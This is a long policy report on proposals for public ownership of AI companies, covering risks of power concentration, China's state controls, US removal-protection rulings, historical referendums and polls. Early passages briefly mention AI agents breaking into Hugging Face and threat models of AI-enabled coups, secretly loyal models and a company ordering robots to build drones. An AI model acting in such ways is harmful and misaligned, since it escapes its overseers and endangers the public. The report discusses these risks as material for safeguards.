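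Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, so the argument for this danger depends on reasoning from ordinary coups. It also assumes that the AI would do what its owner wants. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 suggest that developers cannot yet count on that. A plotter who relied on similar systems might lose control of them, but the attempt could do great harm even if it failed.

Forethought also compares AI to oil. Governments funded mainly by oil need their taxpayers less and often become less accountable to them. Public shareholdings on the scale now under discussion would still leave the government dependent on taxpayers. Even Senator Sanders's estimate of $350 billion a year equals about 7% of federal revenue. The comparison would fit better if AI replaced most workers and the state owned the companies that earned the profits.

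### Who objects, and to what

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, fears how a hostile party in government might use AI. Responding to Senator Sanders's plan, he warned that officials could use AI against conservatives and that it "won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality", as Fortune (2026) reported. He thought the United States might beat China in AI and still end up with something like China's social credit system, which rewards and punishes people for their behaviour.

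Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute distrusts officials of every party. His best evidence comes from broadcasting, where Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened stations' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. Thierer expects officials with a stake in AI companies to put the same pressure on what chatbots say. But Carr made his threats without owning any stations, so the example supports limiting regulators' powers at least as well as it supports keeping the government from owning shares.

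Mike Masnick sees the current president as the problem. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), he describes the proposed 5% stake in OpenAI as "Donald Trump demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". He also accuses technology investors of hypocrisy for denouncing President Biden's mostly voluntary AI policies but keeping quiet about Trump's stakes. The businessman Michael Bloomberg also worries about favouritism. Roytburg (2026), in *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell’*, reports that he thinks ownership would turn Washington from a regulator into a profit-seeking investor and lead to corruption and propaganda.

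These critics would accept different remedies. A law that set the same terms for every company would answer much of Masnick's complaint, because the president would have nothing to bargain over. It would not satisfy Thierer, who objects to the government having that influence at all. Forethought's researchers worry about company executives as well as presidents, so they want more government oversight of AI developers, which Thierer would probably resist.

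These arguments apply even if a government has not abused its power. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being at another person's mercy, so on his view people at a ruler's mercy lose freedom even if the ruler treats them well. But the same could be true of people who depend on a company.

### Does private control concentrate power too?

Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* asks whether the public should entrust AI "solely to a small group of US tech companies". It accuses Elon Musk of buying Twitter to censor political speech, and says Facebook paid a public relations firm to blame Google and George Soros for its troubles. A few founders control much of the industry. Anthropic's seven founders hold a narrow majority of its general shareholder vote, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders have just over half at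 Alphabet. Most Americans have no say in who runs these companies, though they can vote out a president.

Leaving AI in private hands would not remove the risk of a coup. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to plant secret loyalties in AI systems, because they direct the training and have wide authority over their staff. It also describes a scenario in which a chief executive's company automates its own research, builds an industrial empire and orders its robots to make an army of drones when the government tries to break it up.

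A company has no police force, courts or prisons, and it has to obey a government that has all three. Whether public ownership makes power more or less concentrated depends on which rights the government acquires and who exercises them.

| Arrangement | Who would direct the AI | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| Small stake without votes | The present managers | Leaves decisions with them, but gives the government a reason to protect them |
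| Half the votes, held by an independent commission | Managers, whom the commission could block on shareholder votes | Divides power if the commission really is independent |
| One nationalised developer among private rivals | The government | Merges one company's power with the state's |
| A single national project | The government | Merges the whole industry's power with the state's |
| Public option | The government for its own models, companies for theirs | Gives users another choice and the state its own AI |

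Merging an AI company with the government removes an opponent that can refuse the government's demands. Huddleston and DeHaven ask how the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would have gone if the government had been a large shareholder as well as a customer. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued in two courts and won in one of them. Government-appointed managers would probably have accepted the terms, and the public might never have heard about them.

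State ownership could give users some protection in return. The US Constitution's guarantees of free speech and due process bind the government but generally not private companies. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, had to respect free speech because the government had created it and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A nationalised AI company might therefore need a better reason than a private one to ban a user for their opinions. But users would have to discover the violation and sue, and both would be hard if the company quietly changed what its model told people.

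### How China controls companies it does not own

China's government can direct its AI companies without holding most of their shares. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the shareholdings of five leading Chinese AI developers in August. The founder of DeepSeek held 81.6% of its Chinese operating company, while government bodies held 18.1% of Moonshot's, directly or through other companies. State-backed institutions have also invested in DeepSeek, in a funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. An article in The Wire China argues that Beijing's aim was partly to coordinate DeepSeek's products with the rest of the AI supply chain, not simply to support a national champion.

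The size of a government's holding is a poor guide to its control over a company, since a 1% share with a veto can matter more than an 18% holding without one. Some Chinese technology companies have issued "special management shares", or golden shares, usually about 1% of the company or one of its subsidiaries. According to Datenna (2024), such a share carries the right to appoint a director, veto decisions and have a more direct say over content. Sayari (2026) explains that golden shares let media companies raise outside money without the state losing all its influence, and that they became more important as companies like Alibaba and Tencent grew. State bodies had already taken golden shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and in its rival Kuaishou when The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent* reported plans for two more.

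The Communist Party also has branches inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work, and Chinese company law requires businesses to accommodate it. In a private company, the branch usually has no formal right to run the business, but it gives officials a regular channel to managers. Its influence varies widely between companies.

The Chinese government also exerts much of its control over AI through regulation. Since August 2023 public chatbots in China have had to uphold "core socialist values", and many developers must register their models before release. DeepSeek's chatbot avoids discussing the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, although the state owned none of the company when it became famous. The Cairo Review adds that state-owned companies are building large computing centres, so the government can also influence developers by deciding who can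 use the centres.

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider a takeover only in unusual conditions, such as if war broke out over Taiwan or if an indispensable developer resisted its guidance. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licences and direct instructions. The article also finds no evidence that China's AI developers are deeply involved in its military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. Others dispute the claim about China, and a US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military.

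Rejecting nationalisation would not by itself stop a government from controlling what AI systems produce. China's companies have private shareholders but no independent courts in which to challenge the Party's instructions. American companies do have such courts, so in the United States ownership matters less than whether the limits on the executive would survive a president who wanted to remove them.

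### Could a president remove the safeguards?

Proposals for public control often rely on an independent board whose members serve staggered terms, so that no president can replace them all at once. The Federal Trade Commission's five members, for example, served staggered seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats anyway, writing that their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in his favour in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a 1935 precedent, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Court had already let Trump remove members of three other independent agencies while their cases continued, the ABA Journal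 reported.

Senator Sanders's AI fund bill, introduced 11 days before the ruling, would allow the fund's commissioners to be removed only on the same three grounds. That protection is now doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's test, under which an agency has executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Supporters could argue that the fund would only vote its shares, as any investor does. Opponents could reply that the bill directs the commission to use those votes for public aims, such as worker welfare and safety. A board that licensed AI models would have an even weaker case, because it would be regulating companies.

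The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it voted five to four to leave one of the bank's governors, Lisa Cook, in her job while her case continued. The majority relied partly on a long tradition of protecting central banks from politics, which a new AI commission would not have. The ruling was also interim, and DLA Piper notes that Trump could try again after giving Cook notice and a chance to respond.

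Congress can still write rules about how a board votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority large enough to need support from both parties. Suppose the seven-member AI commission, with at most four members from one party, needed five votes to act. If the president dismissed the three members from outside the president's party, the remaining four could not act until the Senate confirmed a replacement. That deadlock would restrain the president if a dangerous use of AI required the commission's approval, because the use would have to wait. But if the commission had to vote to stop the use, the president could go ahead.

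Congress could also require its own consent before the armed forces used certain kinds of AI, but it has a poor record of controlling military action. A 1973 law generally requires presidents to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 President Obama continued air operations over Libya past the deadline, arguing that they did not count as hostilities. The Trump administration captured Venezuela's president in January 2026 without asking Congress first. Courts usually avoid such disputes, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to pass a ban over a president's veto. A law that prohibited a use until Congress voted to allow it would be stronger than one that let Congress object afterwards, although a president might still claim the power as commander-in-chief.

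Forethought would build some limits into the weapons themselves. It suggests requiring several officers to approve orders to a large group of autonomous weapons, letting a court veto unlawful orders, and fitting an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. It also considers a ban on autonomous weapons firing on the country's own citizens. A president could order engineers to remove these limits, but more people would then know about the plan and have a chance to refuse, as some of the South Korean soldiers did.

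Outside auditors would need access to a model's weights, its training data and the full history of its code to have a good chance of finding a secret loyalty. A president could stop them by cancelling their contracts or security clearances. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. In September a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not give them their jobs back. Auditors who worked for Congress would be safer, because the president cannot dismiss the head of its audit office, who serves a 15-year term. The executive could still refuse to let those auditors see a classified project, but a refusal would at least warn Congress that something might be wrong.

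Publication duties have a similar weakness. Forethought wants AI projects to disclose what their models can do, what rules the models follow, and who is using them and with how much computing power. Where secrecy is necessary, it wants legislators from all the major parties to receive the information. A president can classify much of this or stop publishing it. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department posted a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined its voluntary testing programme, then soon took it down. But nobody can reliably withdraw information that other people have copied, so a duty to publish before a model goes into use would be harder to defeat than a duty to report every year.

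Keeping several developers in business is probably the hardest of these safeguards to undo, because a president cannot abolish a large company as easily as dismiss an official. Armed forces that bought AI from more than one developer could also use each developer's AI to check the others'. Such checks would help less if the developers copied each other's code or all gave in to the same political pressure. Rising costs could reduce the number of developers even if the government did nothing. Several private developers might also race each other, so a safeguard against concentrated government power could increase the dangers of a race.

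Forethought hoped that developers' contracts would restrain governments, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from defence work but could not change its terms. Anthropic nevertheless kept its restrictions and continued to sell Claude to other customers. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have rewritten the terms.

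## What happened when voters decided on ownership or on a contested technology?

No national electorate has voted on who should own AI companies. Voters in several places have decided whether the public should own flats, power grids or water services, and whether their country should use nuclear power or genetic engineering.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour | Turnout | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
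| Berlin, 2021 | Take large landlords' flats into common ownership | 57.6% | 73.5% | Not binding |
| Hamburg, 2013 | Buy back the energy grids | 50.9% | About two-thirds | Binding |
| Berlin, 2013 | Take over the electricity grid and set up a public energy supplier | 83.0% | 29.1% | None, because it missed the quorum |
| Italy, 2011 | Repeal two rules that favoured private water companies | About 95% and 96% | About 55% | Binding |
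| Maine, 2023 | Replace two private electricity companies with a public one | About 30% | Under half | Binding if approved |
| Austria, 1978 | Start up the Zwentendorf reactor | 49.5% | 64% | Binding |
| Switzerland, 1998 | Ban several uses of genetic engineering | 33.3% | 41% | Binding if approved |
| Switzerland, 2005 | Stop farmers growing genetically modified crops for five years | 55.7% | 42% | Binding |
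| Sweden, 1980 | Choose one of three plans for nuclear power | No majority | 76% | Advisory |

### Berlin votes to take over its largest landlords

In September 2021, on the day of the federal and state elections, Berliners voted on a resolution about companies that owned more than 3,000 flats in the city. It called on the Senate, Berlin's state government, to bring those flats into common ownership. A new public body would run them, with tenants, staff and other residents in the majority, and its statutes would forbid it to sell them (Landesabstimmungsleiterin Berlin, *Amtliche Mitteilung zum Volksentscheid*, 2021). Yes voters made up 42.3% of the electorate, above the 25% quorum (Landeswahlleiterin Berlin, *Endgültiges Ergebnis ermittelt*, 2021).

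The campaign relied on Article 15 of the German constitution, which allows a law to transfer land, natural resources and "means of production" into common ownership for the purpose of socialisation, provided the same law settles the compensation. Article 15 can cover a whole class of property, whereas ordinary expropriation under Article 14 usually takes a particular property for a particular project, such as a plot of land for a road. Data centres might count as means of production, but no court has had to decide, because no German government has used the article.

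Voters did not know what the takeover would cost. The Senate's estimate in the booklet was more than twice the campaign's, and most of the gap came from the price assumed for each flat. The table compares both estimates with a limit that three parties proposed in 2026.

| Source of the figure | Flats | Total compensation | Per flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, 2021 | 200,000 | €7.3 billion to €13.7 billion | €36,500 to €68,500 |
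| Senate, 2021 | 243,000 | €28.8 billion to €36 billion | €119,000 to €148,000 |
| Left, Greens and Social Democrats, 2026 | 160,000 | €16 billion at most | €100,000 at most |

The campaign wanted compensation set "clearly below market value" and expected rents to pay for it over 40 years. The Senate thought the city would have to supplement the rents with €100 million to €340 million a year, even at the low interest rates of the time. It also warned voters that the resolution would not be binding, because the campaign had not attached a draft law.

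The new mayor, Franziska Giffey, opposed the takeover. Her government appointed a commission of 13 experts, most of them lawyers, which reported in June 2023. A majority concluded that Berlin had the power to socialise the flats and could pay less than market value. A minority thought a takeover would be a disproportionate way to lower rents. By the time the commission reported, the conservative Christian Democrats, who also opposed the takeover, led the city's government.

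That government passed a framework law instead of a takeover law. According to the Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin (2026), the city's law gazette, any later takeover law must show that ordinary regulation would not be enough, and compensation calculations must start from market value. The framework law does not take effect until March 2028. In September 2026 the city still had not taken over any flats, as the tenants' association Berliner Mieterverein complained in *Pünktlich zum Wahlkampfauftakt startete eine Beispiellose Kampagne gegen die Vergesellschaftung von Wohnungen* (2026).

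The Left party revived the plan that month, when it won the most votes in the state election and made socialisation a condition of joining a government. In October it agreed with the Greens and the Social Democrats to take over the flats of companies that own at least 10,000 in the city, which would affect about 160,000 homes, according to Público's *Die Linke, Los Verdes y los socialdemócratas acuerdan expropiar 160.000 viviendas* (2026). The parties aim to present a bill in mid-2028 and would proceed only if the city's finances allowed it (EconoTimes' *Berlin Parties Seek €16 Billion Limit on Housing Compensation* (2026)). This version would affect fewer companies than the one voters approved, and compensation per flat could be higher than the campaign had expected.

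In July 2026 the federal government's coalition parties agreed on a law to prevent states from socialising private rented housing. *Vergesellschaftung in Berlin* (2026), from the Social Democrats' party newspaper vorwärts, explains why that may be difficult. The constitution lets federal law displace state law on socialisation, but the Constitutional Court held in 2021 that a federal law may not exist solely to stop the states from legislating. A law requiring compensation at full market value in cash might survive and would make socialisation much more expensive. n-tv's *Bundesregierung ist beim Enteignungsverbot noch nicht weiter* (2026) reports that the federal government had made no further progress by 19 October.

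The three parties negotiating a coalition in Berlin expect to finish their agreement in January 2027 and then put it to their members or a party conference (dpa, *Koalitionsvertrag soll bis Anfang 2027 stehen*, 2026). By early December, warnings of a budget emergency had led them to lower expectations (Rada, *Koalitionsverhandlungen in Berlin*, 2026). The campaigners have written their own bill and plan to seek a second referendum, which would be binding. A federal law could block that as well.

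### Two German votes on energy grids

Hamburg voted on 22 September 2013, the day of the federal election. The proposal required the city's government and parliament to take all necessary and lawful steps to bring the electricity, gas and district heating networks fully into public ownership. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds could vote for the first time, according to the city's guide for young voters, Jugendinfozentrum Hamburg's *Volksentscheid Energienetze Hamburg* (2013). The proposal won by less than two percentage points.

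Hamburg's mayor, Olaf Scholz, had campaigned against full city ownership of the energy networks because he thought the quarter stakes the city had recently bought in all three were enough. But the city's constitution made the referendum result binding, and the contracts that let private companies run the electricity and gas grids were about to expire. The city bought the electricity grid in 2014, the gas grid in 2018 and the heating network in 2019.

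The heating network was the hardest to buy. In 2014 the city negotiated an option to buy it for at least €950 million, but when the time came, a valuer put its worth at only about €645 million. Critics doubted that budget law allowed the city to pay so much above the valuation. The government argued that the network was worth more to a city that already owned other energy companies, and it paid the higher price.

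Berlin's energy campaigners, unlike Hamburg's, wrote a complete law, which would have created a public energy supplier and a grid company with directly elected board members. The Senate declined to hold the vote on federal election day and scheduled it for a Sunday six weeks later. Supporters outnumbered opponents almost five to one, but the official report, Landesabstimmungsleiterin Berlin's *Volksentscheid über die Rekommunalisierung der Berliner Energieversorgung* (2013), gives 599,588 votes in favour. That was 24.1% of the electorate, about 21,000 votes short of the 25% quorum. Had the vote been held on federal election day, when more than 70% of Berliners voted, the law would almost certainly have passed.

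Two years earlier Berliners had approved a law forcing the city to publish its contracts with the private part-owners of the water company. Turnout was 27.5%, lower than in the energy vote, but 98.2% voted in favour, just enough to meet the quorum. The city bought back the private owners' shares in 2012 and 2013, although the law did not require it to.

Berlin also eventually bought its electricity grid, paying the Swedish company Vattenfall about €2.1 billion in 2021. The city now owns the grid even though the referendum to acquire it failed, but it owns none of the flats covered by the referendum that passed. The failed vote may have kept the issue on the political agenda, but by 2021 Vattenfall was also willing to sell, and the city had spent years fighting the company in court over the right to run the grid.

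### What Italy's water vote did and did not change

Italians can use a referendum to repeal all or part of a law, but not to write a new one. In June 2011 they repealed a rule that pushed councils to bring private companies into local services, including water. They also removed from water bills a guaranteed return of 7% on invested capital.

A repeal is valid only if more than half the electorate votes. Opponents of repeal therefore did best by staying at home, so the huge majorities are a poor measure of how many people disagreed. The vote took place three months after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, and the same ballot included a question on the government's plan for new nuclear power stations, which probably raised turnout.

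Both repeals took effect immediately. That August the government brought back much of the rule on private companies for local services other than water. In 2012 the Constitutional Court struck this down because it went against the referendum. The return on capital proved harder to abolish. A national regulator designed new water charges that covered the cost of financing investment, and campaigners accused it of restoring the same profit under a different name. The courts sided with the regulator.

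Naples turned its water company into a public body without shareholders, but few other large cities followed. The vote had removed a pressure to privatise but had not required any council to buy anything.

### Maine and the effect of campaign money

In November 2023, Maine voters rejected a proposal to create Pine Tree Power, a public company with a mostly elected board, to buy out the state's two large electricity companies. About 70% voted against it, even though one of the two, Central Maine Power, was unpopular after years of billing complaints. Central Maine Power belonged to a group controlled by Iberdrola of Spain. The other company, Versant, was already publicly owned, but by the Canadian city of Calgary.

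The existing companies' owners spent nearly $40 million on the campaign, or roughly $140 for each vote against. Supporters spent a little over $1 million, or roughly $10 for each vote in favour. Much of the opponents' advertising was about the price, which they predicted would be $13.5 billion. Supporters expected a much lower price and promised that cheaper borrowing would eventually reduce charges. They could not give voters a firm figure because the proposal left the price to negotiation or a court.

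On the same day, about 65% of voters backed a measure proposed by the companies' side to require a statewide vote before a public electricity company could borrow more than $1 billion. About 86% supported a ban on election spending by foreign governments and companies they partly own. Calgary's spending on the campaign was one reason for the ban, which federal courts later blocked.

Money alone probably does not explain a gap of 40 points. In California in 2010, the electricity company PG&E spent about $46 million on a measure that would have required a two-thirds vote before a local government could start or expand a public electricity service. The measure lost, although its opponents had only around $100,000. Voters in Boulder, Colorado, narrowly approved plans for a city electricity company in 2011, although the private supplier, Xcel, heavily outspent the supporters. Boulder then spent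 nearly a decade in legal and regulatory disputes over which equipment it could take and at what price, and in 2020 its voters agreed to stay with Xcel.

PG&E lost when it asked voters for a change, while Maine's companies successfully defended the status quo. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999), a study of American ballot measures, found that business groups are much better at blocking proposals than at passing them. But Thomas Stratmann pointed out in 2006 that groups often spend most when they expect a close contest, which can hide the effect of their money. After allowing for this, he found that advertising for and against Californian measures worked about equally well.

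Whichever of them is right, $40 million would not be a large sum for a leading AI company defending itself against a takeover. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much in about five hours.

### Austria and Switzerland limit a technology

By 1978 Austria had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Parliament had passed a law to start it up, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put the law to a referendum that November, expecting to win. He lost by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if voters rejected the law, so some conservatives who favoured nuclear power may have voted no to force him out. He stayed in office and won the next election with a larger majority.

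The ballot is therefore weak evidence of what Austrians thought about reactors, but it settled what would happen to the one at Zwentendorf. In December 1978 parliament banned nuclear power stations unless a new referendum allowed them, and in 1999 it put a ban in the constitution. The plant never produced nuclear power, though its owners had spent billions of schillings on it. Other countries later used it for spare parts and training.

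Switzerland voted on two different proposals about genetic engineering. The 1998 initiative would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of any modified organism into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. It therefore threatened medical research and the country's large drug companies as well as farming. Scientists marched against it in Zurich, the drug industry paid for an expensive campaign, and every canton voted no. During the campaign the government had promised stricter rules as an alternative, and parliament passed a gene technology law in 2003.

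The 2005 initiative barred farmers from growing genetically modified crops or keeping modified animals for five years, but did not cover medicine or research. It won a majority in every canton. The government used the time to fund a research programme, which in 2012 reported no evidence of harm to health or the environment from the modified plants it studied. Parliament nevertheless extended the five-year moratorium repeatedly, most recently to 2030, partly because Swiss farmers and shoppers saw little benefit in the crops.

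### Sweden's three ways to phase out nuclear power

Nuclear power had divided Swedish politics for years before the referendum of March 1980. Thorbjörn Fälldin of the Centre Party became prime minister in 1976 after promising to phase it out, but his coalition partners disagreed, and the government broke up over the issue in 1978. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, had supported nuclear power and resisted a referendum, but they agreed to one within days of the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in March 1979. By the time of the vote, Fälldin was leading a new coalition, and each of its three parties backed a different option.

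Sweden had six reactors in operation and six more finished or under construction. Voters could choose one of three "lines" or cast a blank vote, as 3.3% did.

| Option | Main supporters | Plan for the reactors | Ownership of power stations | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Moderates (conservatives) | Phase them out as the need for electricity allowed, using up to 12 in the meantime | No change proposed | 18.9% |
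| Line 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same as Line 1 | State and municipalities to own nuclear and other important new power stations | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and Communists | Close the six working reactors within ten years and never start the others | No change proposed | 38.7% |

Lines 1 and 2 described the phase-out in the same words. The Social Democrats did not want to share an option with the Moderates, so they added promises on the back of the ballot paper about saving energy, public ownership and taking excess profits from hydroelectric power. The Moderates could not support public ownership, which kept the two lines separate.

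All three options described themselves as a phase-out, and anyone who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently had to vote for one of them or leave the ballot blank. Yet Lines 1 and 2 would first have doubled the number of working reactors. The result supported several claims:

- Nearly 97% had voted for an option that promised to end nuclear power.
- 58% had voted to finish and use all 12 reactors.
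- No option had won a majority, and Line 2 had beaten Line 3 by less than half a percentage point.

Line 2 was probably the best compromise. Most Line 1 voters would presumably have preferred it to Line 3, which would have closed the reactors within ten years, and most Line 3 voters would probably have preferred it to Line 1. If so, it would have beaten either one in a two-way vote. But it set no deadline, and "the need for electricity" could justify keeping a reactor open for decades.

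The vote settled even less about ownership, because the 39.1% for Line 2 does not measure how many Swedes wanted the state and municipalities to own power stations. Voters who wanted both public ownership and a rapid phase-out had no option that combined them. A Social Democrat who cared only about jobs in heavy industry might have chosen Line 2 without reading the back of the ballot paper.

Parliament interpreted the result that June by approving the 12 reactors and setting 2010 as the date for closing the last one, based on a working life of about 25 years. The date was not on the ballot, although many Swedes later remembered voting for it. All 12 reactors were running by 1985.

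After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Sweden's parliament decided that the first two reactors would close in the mid-1990s, but in 1991 three parties agreed to drop that timetable. A new agreement in 1997 abandoned the 2010 deadline for closing all reactors and provided for the closure of the two at Barsebäck, just across the water from Copenhagen. They closed in 1999 and 2005. Their owner, Sydkraft, fought the closure in court, then accepted a settlement that gave it a share in another nuclear plant and cost the state billions of kronor.

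In June 2010, the year in which the last reactor should have closed, parliament voted by 174 to 172 to allow new reactors to replace old ones. Companies shut four more reactors between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the reactors were losing money. Six of the original 12 still produce electricity. In 2024 the law stopped limiting the number of reactors and restricting them to existing sites, and in 2025 parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for new ones.

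Swedish governments never held a second referendum, and the law did not require one. They could argue that circumstances had changed, since climate change had hardly figured in the 1980 campaign. Opponents replied that parliament had broken a promise to the voters. Both arguments are reasonable, because the ballot did not specify what conditions would end the phase-out or who could change it.

Parliament did not carry out Line 2's ownership promise as a general policy either. The state already owned much of the nuclear industry through Vattenfall, but other companies kept their stakes. Swedish municipalities later sold their shares in Sydkraft, and the German company E.ON took control of it in 2001. Uniper, E.ON's former power station business, now owns most of the Oskarshamn plant. The German government took over Uniper in 2022, which put most of the plant under German public ownership.

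### Why governments carried out some votes and not others

Four things seem to have mattered: a legal text that took effect without further decisions, an agreed price, an authority able to act, and a clear question. The table applies them to the votes that called for action or stopped it.

| Vote | Legal text or duty | Price | Authority able to act | Clear choice | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
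| Austria, 1978 | Yes | Nothing to buy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland, 2005 | Yes | Nothing to buy | Yes | Yes | Yes, and extended |
| Hamburg, 2013 | Binding duty, no bill | Negotiated later | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 2019 |
| Italy, 2011 | Yes, but only a repeal | Nothing to buy | Yes | Only on what to remove | Partly |
| Sweden, 1980 | No | None for public ownership | Yes | No | Partly, then reversed |
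| Berlin, 2021 | No | Disputed | Uncertain | Mostly | Not by December 2026 |

Hamburg and Berlin make the most useful comparison. In both cities, the mayor opposed the proposal and the vote was not on a finished law. Hamburg's mayor was legally required to carry out the result, while Berlin's could appoint a commission. Hamburg also had expiring contracts and owners it could negotiate with, so it never had to rely on a constitutional article that had not been used before. Hamburg could manage a dispute over €300 million, whereas the two sides' estimates in Berlin differed by at least €15 billion.

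A drafted law is not essential if the result binds the government in some other way, and Berlin's energy campaigners found that having one is not enough. The price matters before the vote as well as after it, because opponents can frighten voters with a high estimate, as they did in Maine.

Six votes cannot show which factor matters most, and one difference between them bears on all four factors. In Austria and Switzerland, the state only had to block an activity, which cost it little and needed no cooperation from the losing side. The takeovers required the public to find money, agree a price and then run what it had bought. On this evidence, a government could carry out a vote against training or releasing a defined kind of AI model more easily than a vote to buy the company that made it. This holds only if the definition is as clear as "start up Zwentendorf" and the developers are within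 the government's jurisdiction.

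## What do polls, citizens' assemblies and ballot initiatives show about AI?

No country has voted on AI, so the evidence on what people want comes from polls, small groups that studied the subject together, and campaigns that tried to put AI measures on the ballot.

### Do 69% of Americans want half of the AI companies?

In July 2026 news outlets reported that 69% of Americans supported the central idea of Senator Sanders's bill. The figure came from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 adults, employed or not, on 18 and 19 June. Some reports, such as Cawley's *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (2026), described the respondents as workers. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) correctly described them as adults.

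The 69% came from a random half of Verasight's sample, 849 people who were asked about a bill from "a Senator" that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The other 841 were asked the same question with Bernie Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported the bill. The margin of error on the gap between the two groups is a little over five points, so Sanders's name may have reduced support, but the difference could also be due to chance.

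Verasight found that 21% of respondents strongly supported the unnamed senator's bill, 48% "somewhat" supported it and 12% strongly opposed it. Verasight did not offer "not sure" as an answer to this question. It did offer a similar option when it asked in the same survey whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, and 56% said they did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion. Some of the 48% who "somewhat" supported the bill probably knew too little about it to have an opinion.

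The question also left out what the transfer might cost, who would lose by it and what critics thought of it. Few respondents could have heard those arguments elsewhere, since Verasight began the survey on the day Sanders published his bill. The result shows that the idea appeals to people when they first hear of it, even though a proposal to take half of an industry's stock might have shocked them.

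Regulation was even more popular. In the same survey, 89% wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful AI systems before release, and 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block a system that posed a risk. Like the question about stock, these questions had no "not sure" option or opposing arguments, so the results can be fairly compared.

### A stake, a dividend or nationalisation

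The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, wants Democratic politicians to campaign for nationalisation. Its article *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports a September poll of Democratic voters, which the article's author commissioned from the Center for Strategic Politics. The poll asked about "public ownership and operation", which goes much further than a shareholding. Large majorities wanted it for healthcare and the electricity grid, and a slight majority for the railways. For AI, the article reports only that supporters far outnumbered opponents. This suggests that public ownership of AI lacked majority support even among Democrats, and that many were undecided.

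Other polls asked about payments to the public. In July, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let 1,000 adults choose as many as they liked from a list of seven policies. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. In March, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, asked 6,594 people how the government should protect those who lose their jobs to AI.

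In August 2025, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked about the 10% stake in Intel that the government had already arranged, and gave the price, about $9 billion in grants.

| What the question proposed | Poll | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI companies' stock for a public fund | Verasight, June 2026 | 69%, or 64% with Sanders's name |
| A dividend for everyone from a tax on AI | Verasight, July 2026 | 40% chose it from a list |
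| Direct payments to people as the main protection against job losses | Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 17%, against 54% for creating jobs |
| The government's 10% stake in Intel | Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | 43%, with 38% against |
| A significant government stake in a private company | Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | 23% called it appropriate |

These figures cannot show how much each word matters, because the polls also differed in samples, dates and form. Choosing a policy from a list, for example, takes more enthusiasm than agreeing to one when asked. The Napolitan poll gives the best comparison because the same people answered questions about the Intel stake and the general principle behind it. Many who accepted the stake would not endorse the principle. A campaign for public shareholdings in AI would therefore probably do better by proposing a particular fund and payment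 than by using the word "nationalise".

Blue Rose reached the opposite conclusion to the People's Policy Project, saying that voters do not want the government "to run the industry or hand out checks". Its figures support the claim about checks, since only 17% put direct payments first. But none of its published questions asked who should run the industry, so that part of the conclusion is the firm's own interpretation.

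Naming the Trump administration could change the answers too. The phrase "fund owned by the American public" leaves out that a president would nominate the people in charge of it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Some Democrats who like the idea of a public fund would presumably like it less if a question put Trump's appointees in charge, while some Republicans might like it more. Verasight's experiment with Sanders's name tested the effect of naming who proposed the bill, not who would control the shares.

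General distrust of government has weakened. In June, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) found that 52% of voters considered large technology companies the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. Still, voters who fear technology companies may prefer to break them up or regulate them rather than have the government become their largest shareholder.

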